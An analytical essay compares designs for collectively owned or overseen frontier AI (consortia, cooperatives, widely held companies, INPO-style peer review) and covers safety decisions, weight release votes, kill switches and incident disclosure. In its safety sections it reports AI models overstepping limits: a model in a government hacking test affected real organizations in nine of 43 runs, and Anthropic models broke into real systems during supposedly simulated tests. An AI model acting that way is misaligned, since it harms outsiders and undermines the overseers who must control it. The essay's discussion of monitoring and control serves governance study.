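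Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI" only as a threat that other countries could make to get a better deal from the United States. Middle powers, meaning rich or technically advanced countries other than the United States and China, could use a coalition either to build a model or to bargain for a share in someone else's.

Removing the United States would solve the problem of the permanent majority. If Forethought's eight other founders voted by the size of their economies, Germany would have about 24 percent, Japan 21 and Britain 19, so any decision would need the agreement of at least three countries. But the coalition would lose the member that was going to pay more than half of the bill, and Washington could tempt any remaining member to leave by offering it favourable access. The coalition would be most fragile if its purpose was to bargain, since a member that expects the others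 to settle has a strong reason to settle first.

A threat to build a model also has to be credible. If EFAI spent a whole year's computing time on one training run, using chips like those that companies bought in 2023 at 40 percent of their top speed, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is enough for a serious model, but only about a seventh of the 10²⁷ operations above which Forethought's treaty would require members to ask permission. Germany and the Netherlands could therefore belong to both projects, and the larger one would probably not see the smaller as a rival. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that Mistral AI, Airbus, BMW and five other companies promised on the day of EFAI's launch to speed up AI development in Europe. That promise shows some willingness to cooperate, but a joint company would require them to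 share costs and give up control.

### Cooperatives and commons

The Collective Intelligence Project's recommendations would give the public a formal part in companies' decisions without changing who owns them. In 2023 the Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow the result. This approach avoids the problem of raising capital, because investors continue to provide it. But the company chooses which questions to ask and can ignore the answers. Participants own no part of the company, so they can't sell it or stop its owners from selling it.

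Garrido-Merchán's proposal for stewardship by communities goes further, but the people who produce the data and those who depend on the model want different things. Writers whose work trained the model want payment, while users want a cheap service. If a million users and 10,000 writers had one vote each, the writers would have about 1 percent of the votes, and the users could set their pay at zero. Letting each group vote separately, as British building societies did with savers and borrowers, would give both groups a veto. That would protect the writers, but a dispute over pay could leave the commons unable to change its rules.

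Money is a more immediate obstacle. A commons would have to rent the chips for a frontier model or depend on gifts of computing time, as BLOOM did. It could realistically govern datasets, specialized models and the services that run them, but to govern a frontier model it would need a sponsor, who could then set conditions.

### Let everyone buy shares

The rival approach accepts investor ownership and tries to spread it widely. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that companies develop AGI under government regulation while people and institutions worldwide buy their shares. He presents this as a smaller departure from current practice than an AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, because it relies on company law and property rights that investors already understand.

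The proposal deals well with the problems that have defeated most collective AI projects. Investors would supply capital for as long as they expected a profit, and shareholders who disagreed with the company could sell their shares without breaking it up. Shareholders also mostly want the same thing, which by Hansmann's reasoning makes the company easy to govern. Foreign governments might be less inclined to race if their citizens and pension funds stood to gain from the leading company's success.

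Broad share ownership is a much weaker way of sharing control than of sharing profits. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a billion people could together own a tenth of the company by investing about $85 each, but none of them would have a reason to spend an afternoon studying how it was run. Managers or a founder could easily take control, particularly if some shares carried extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg's do at Meta. People with no savings would have no shares at all. Because every owner would profit from sales, regulators would be left to protect outsiders from a dangerous model.

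This last objection is weaker if the regulators are good. A government that could stop a dangerous release would not need to own the company. Supporters of collective ownership have to argue both that regulation will fail or come too late and that a council of owners would do better. So far they have argued the first point much more thoroughly than the second.

### The designs compared

In the table below, "evidence" means a judgement follows from the design's own rules or plans, or from the record of an AI project of the same kind. "Analogy" means it depends on organizations in other industries, or on theory. Only six of the 27 judgements are based on evidence, and the ratings of high, moderate and low are rough.

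| Design | Capture | Free-riding | Demutualization | Decision paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AGI project | High: the United States wins every ordinary vote (evidence) | Moderate: outsiders get rewards for not racing (analogy) | Low: the largest owner would rather keep control (analogy) | Low on ordinary decisions (evidence) |
| European Future AI Initiative | Moderate: private partners could threaten to stop paying (analogy) | High: anyone can use open research (evidence) | Moderate: it plans to pass ventures to investors (evidence) | Moderate: the launch slipped by most of a year (evidence) |
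| CERN for AI | Moderate: large funders get better terms (analogy) | Moderate: CERN's members kept paying (analogy) | Low if it publishes its work, higher if it has secrets to sell (analogy) | Moderate: members may fight over the site (analogy) |
| Airbus for AI | Moderate: the main partners can each refuse (analogy) | High: partners can overcharge the joint company (analogy) | High: success encourages a merger (analogy) | Moderate: partners must agree on each new product (analogy) |
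| Middle-power coalition | Low: no member has a majority (analogy) | High: each can wait for the others to pay (analogy) | Low: states value their independence (analogy) | High: several governments must agree (analogy) |
| Cooperative or commons | Moderate: technical staff know far more than members (analogy) | High: BLOOM's users did not fund a successor (evidence) | Low with an asset lock (analogy) | Moderate: users and data producers want different things (analogy) |
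| Widely held company | High: small shareholders cannot supervise managers (analogy) | Moderate: each leaves supervision to the rest (analogy) | Does not apply: investors already own it | Low: most owners want profit (analogy) |

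## Safety decisions under collective control

Members of a jointly owned AI laboratory would have to decide how much to spend on safety, how to test a model, whether to publish its weights, when to shut it down and what to tell outsiders after an accident. Deadlock is harmless in some of these decisions and dangerous in others, so one voting rule may not suit them all.

### Funding safety work

Free-riding is the main threat to safety funding, because any developer can use a published method for making models safer without helping to pay for it. Suppose a study costs 100 and would prevent 300 of expected damage worldwide, 75 of it in the United States. The United States would not pay for the study alone. In Forethought's AGI project, it would pay 78 percent of the cost while the nine founders were the only investors, and would vote no because 78 is more than 75. Once investors had bought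 all the shares on sale, it would pay about 58 percent and vote yes. The American vote would decide the matter in both cases, because budgets are an ordinary decision.

A compulsory shared budget should therefore pay for more safety work than voluntary contributions would. The evidence is mostly Olson's theory and public goods games, but one figure from the industry also fits. In 2023 four AI companies and several foundations set up a joint AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, less than 0.01 percent of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 funding round. Companies spend much more on safety research in their own laboratories. Free-riding predicts this, since each company can apply its own research to its own products first, but companies may also prefer to work with their own staff.

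### Testing before release

Testing is most likely to fail through capture by the people who run the laboratory, because they choose which results reach the board. If their income or reputation depends on a release, they can pick easy tests, or report an awkward result where few directors will notice it, as the Co-operative Bank's managers did with their warning about capital.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has described how an outside tester can also lose some independence. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have dropped out without the public knowing. The companies could also redact confidential information, and METR objected only when it thought a redaction was important. METR left out some unflattering claims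 that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions but acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

A consortium could improve on this by writing the tester's right of access into its charter. The tests might still be careless, even if a government ran them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes what happened when the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

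Members would also have to agree on what a capability test result means. In experiments, cooperation collapsed when groups did not know where danger began, and capability tests seldom show exactly where it begins.

### Releasing the weights

Forethought treats releasing a model's weights as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). How hard it is to get two-thirds of the votes depends on who holds voting shares.

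| Who holds voting shares | US share of votes | Who can reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the nine founders | 78% | The United States alone |
| The founders, plus other countries with 11% of the equity | 67% | The United States alone, exactly |
| Everyone, so that all equity votes | 52% | The United States with 14.7% more |

If all equity votes, the eight other founders' 15 percent brings the total to 67 percent, which clears the threshold by a third of a percentage point. If the eight split that 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, the founders would need every one of them except New Zealand to reach the threshold without votes from later members. The later members and other countries hold the remaining 33 percent, which is too little to block a decision.

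The required number of founders is a more reliable check, because any four founders can block a major decision, whoever else has votes. The United States can also block one alone, because everyone else together has at most 48 percent of the votes. But the founder requirement appears only in Forethought's summary. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes and does not require any number of founders to agree. Under the draft, as long as only the founders held voting shares, the United States could release the weights or amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement. The omission is probably an oversight, but negotiators would have to correct it before the first vote.

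Under the founders' condition, deadlock is the safer outcome for this decision. Four founders who think a release is reckless can keep the weights private. They could still approve a release later, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The greater threat is that the weights get out without a vote. If every member has a copy, each pays for its own security but shares the damage from a theft with everyone else, so each has reason to spend too little. If nine members each held a complete copy, and each copy had a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be

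1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17 percent

This prediction relies on SWIFT's experience of thefts from banks, because no group of states has yet shared the weights of a secret frontier model. A community project that exists to publish its model faces a different problem, since people can remove the safeguards from the published copies.

### Halting a model in use

Halting a model is much more vulnerable to decision paralysis. By the time a model shows dangerous behaviour, ministries and companies in the member countries may depend on it. A shutdown would disrupt their work the same day, while the danger might be uncertain and fall mostly on other people. The Wolverhampton locksmiths could not bring themselves to dismiss each other even as their money ran out, and ITER's members took about eighteen months to choose a site. These cases show that members put off painful decisions in ordinary times, but neither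 involved an emergency, and members might act faster if they were frightened.

Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include halting a model. If a halt counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can order or refuse one. But the list includes "when to deploy a model", and a lawyer could argue that this covers taking a model out of service. Any four founders could then block a halt, although the same rule also lets them block a release. They could also block a halt imposed as a penalty for breaking the project's agreements, because the list includes enforcement of those agreements.

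For a rough comparison, suppose that only founders vote and that each judges independently. Suppose also that each founder has a 60 percent chance of recognizing that a dangerous model must stop, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a safe model must stop.

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of halting a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Six founders, including the United States | 36% | Almost zero |
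| The United States alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any three founders | 97% | 0.8% |
| Any one founder | Over 99.9% | 37% |

Letting any three founders halt a model seems the best rule, provided it takes a larger majority to restart it. Real founders would all rely on the same laboratory for information, so their judgments would not be independent. If the laboratory misled them, they would all be wrong.

A halt can also happen without a vote. Under the draft treaty, the project would follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out in advance the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. If that policy required a model to be switched off at a stated threshold unless the members voted to continue, the model would stay off while they delayed. Adopting the policy would still take two-thirds of the votes, but the members would probably agree more easily before they knew which of them would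 lose by it.

### Kill switches and split weights

Forethought also proposes two physical safeguards, mainly in case the United States tries to take over the project. One would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. Presumably each leader could act alone, because a switch that needed American consent would be useless against an American takeover. This arrangement, which corresponds to the last row of the table, would make a halt very easy, but a government could also threaten to use its switch in a dispute over contracts or the budget.

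The other safeguard is to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that only six or more together could decrypt them. Cryptographers have known how to do something similar with a key since 1979. They hide the key *s* in a formula with five random numbers,

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

and give the first founder *f*(1), the second *f*(2) and so on. Any six of these values are enough to work out *s*, while five reveal nothing about it. A thief would then have to rob six founders. If each had a 2 percent chance of losing its part in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing six would be about one in 200 million. One flaw in software that all nine used would make the true figure much higher.

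Splitting protects a model only while it is stored. The data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy them. Half of the project's computing would be on American soil, where the American government could also remove a kill switch if it were willing to break the treaty openly.

With both devices, one founder could stop the model, and if the shutdown erased the decrypted copy, six would have to agree before it ran again. The model would then stay off by default. However, the draft treaty mentions neither device.

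### How much a slow vote costs

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest measurements of AI *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a delay of *t* months, it grows by a factor of

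2^(*t*/3.6)

During a delay as long as Intelsat's 60-day fallback, the best time horizon would grow by about half. Over eighteen months, the time ITER's members spent arguing over a site, it would grow 32-fold.

These figures describe the newest models, not changes in a deployed model while its owners debate. The delay still matters because tests and rules go out of date, and because members would find it harder to halt their model if competitors had released much better ones in the meantime.

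The pace of AI progress is disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such measurements come from benchmarks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and OpenAI's grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Even if the true doubling time were twice as long, horizons would still grow nearly sixfold in eighteen months. A consortium that took eighteen months to agree on a safety rule would therefore be writing it for outdated models.

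### Disclosing incidents

A member may free-ride by hiding an incident that the others need to know about, as one of SWIFT's banks did after a theft. A laboratory's managers may also hide an incident from the members, which is a form of capture.

Developers sometimes don't know about their own models' safety incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests that were meant to be simulated. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July 2026. It found the fourth, which that search had missed, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is only one example, but it supports giving an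 outside body regular access to members' records instead of waiting for members to report their own incidents.

The main international promise on disclosure is still vague. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They supported sharing timely information about serious incidents and agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers committed to having a way to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, but the declaration does not specify who would decide to use it.

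### The nuclear operators' institute

America's nuclear power companies are the best counterexample to these predictions. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, the country's utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and govern. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it. INPO does not publish the grades but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses the grades when it sets their premiums.

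Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another bad accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also ties them together financially. If one reactor causes damage beyond its own insurance, the owners of all the others have to contribute, and their share can exceed $100 million per reactor. A utility that free-rides on the others' caution puts their money at risk, so they have good reason to inspect it.

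In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced just over 60 percent of the electricity it could have. By 2010, a typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced about 90 percent. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, gave these figures that year to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period, and a plant earns more when it shuts down less often. Every utility joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members to compare.

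The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows more clearly how INPO's pressure worked. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had largely dismissed the institute's criticism for years. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The peers could force out the managers only after a regulator had shut the plant. Peer inspection can also miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

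### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to INPO in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes advice on testing and security and helped set up the AI Safety Fund. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
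|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear operator | Several leading AI companies |
| Inspections | Each plant, about every two years | None announced |
| Pressure on a careless member | Grades, other executives and insurance premiums | Mainly reputation |
| Liability for another member's accident | Yes, by federal law | No |
| Competition between members at the start | Little, since most were regional monopolies | Intense |

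The missing inspections would be the easiest to add, since the members could agree to them at any time. The lack of shared liability is more serious. An AI disaster might bring strict regulation for the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did, but competitors might also gain the customers of the company that caused it. An insurer would also have trouble setting premiums, because there are few past accidents to learn from and the product changes every few months.

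Competition may be a smaller obstacle to safety than it looks. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse at American nuclear plants after utilities sold them to companies that had to compete for customers. But those plants used established technology and were already overseen by INPO and a strong regulator. AI companies would be starting without either kind of oversight.

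AI companies also disagree about whether they want a regulator. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. Anthropic wants an agency that could block dangerous releases, while Meta rejects review before release and warns that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. Google's proposal is the closest to INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. The industry would pay for a new body under government supervision, and developers would submit their own certification to it before releasing a much more capable model. Auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures, whereas INPO's inspectors judge how well the plant itself runs.

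The nuclear industry created INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may also have to wait for a crisis. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but an industry can't count on its crisis being that mild.

### When one company decides

A private company can halt a model in an afternoon, without asking nine governments. But the people who decide also earn money from the model, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account of the risks.

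Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how far that account can be checked. The company rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

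Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. That is to its credit, but it means the public learned of these weaknesses with the company's permission. Anthropic did use its power to redact a few weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers. If the members of a consortium stopped competing, they would have less reason to keep such evidence from one another, but they would still want to hide it from outsiders.

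Companies also judge whether they have crossed their own safety thresholds. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from this was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

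Private control can also leave a safety gap open for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's systems for collecting human feedback ran without the filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August risk report.

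Collective ownership would not by itself solve the problem that most worried METR's reviewers. If nobody has a reliable test for misalignment, a council of governments would have to make safety decisions on the same weak evidence as a company, and would take longer. The council's advantage would be that some of its decision-makers had no revenue to lose. That advantage would be largest before the first release, because it shrinks as members come to depend on the model.

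### A single overseer or a network

Governments could also jointly supervise private laboratories without owning one. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for compulsory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks United Nations members to consider an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

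Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch, and more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. The United States and China were missing (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). The proposed institution could convene a meeting, but the call does not give it the power to stop a model. If the best time horizon keeps doubling at its current rate, it will have tripled by the time a conference meets six months after a model crosses a threshold.

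Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, six of the AGI project's nine proposed founders, signed either this call at its launch or the Paris Declaration. Those six could meet the founders' condition for a major decision, and any four of them could block one. But together they would have less than 15 percent of the equity, so they could not pass a major decision without the United States.

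Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call's demands for testing and reporting but has doubts about a new central institution. He argues that the Internet became global without one. Separate organizations managed its technical standards, addresses and names. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the network in 1988, response teams formed in many countries and sectors, and in 1990 they created a forum to share what they learned. Komaitis wants AI institutes to work the same way, with common standards, so that a test in London can be compared with one in Nairobi. A local institute might also notice risks in its own languages and public services that a distant one would miss.

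Using several institutes seems a good way to organize testing and disclosure, because several are harder to capture than one and a mistake by one need not mislead the rest. But the institutes could still free-ride by leaving the expensive tests to whichever had the most money, and they would all need access to models that a few companies control. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the Internet and asks for secure ways to give accredited institutes that access.

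The network is less helpful when somebody has to halt a model. An Internet response team can protect its own systems without waiting for other teams, but an institute in Nairobi cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. That power would remain with the data centre's operator and the US government.
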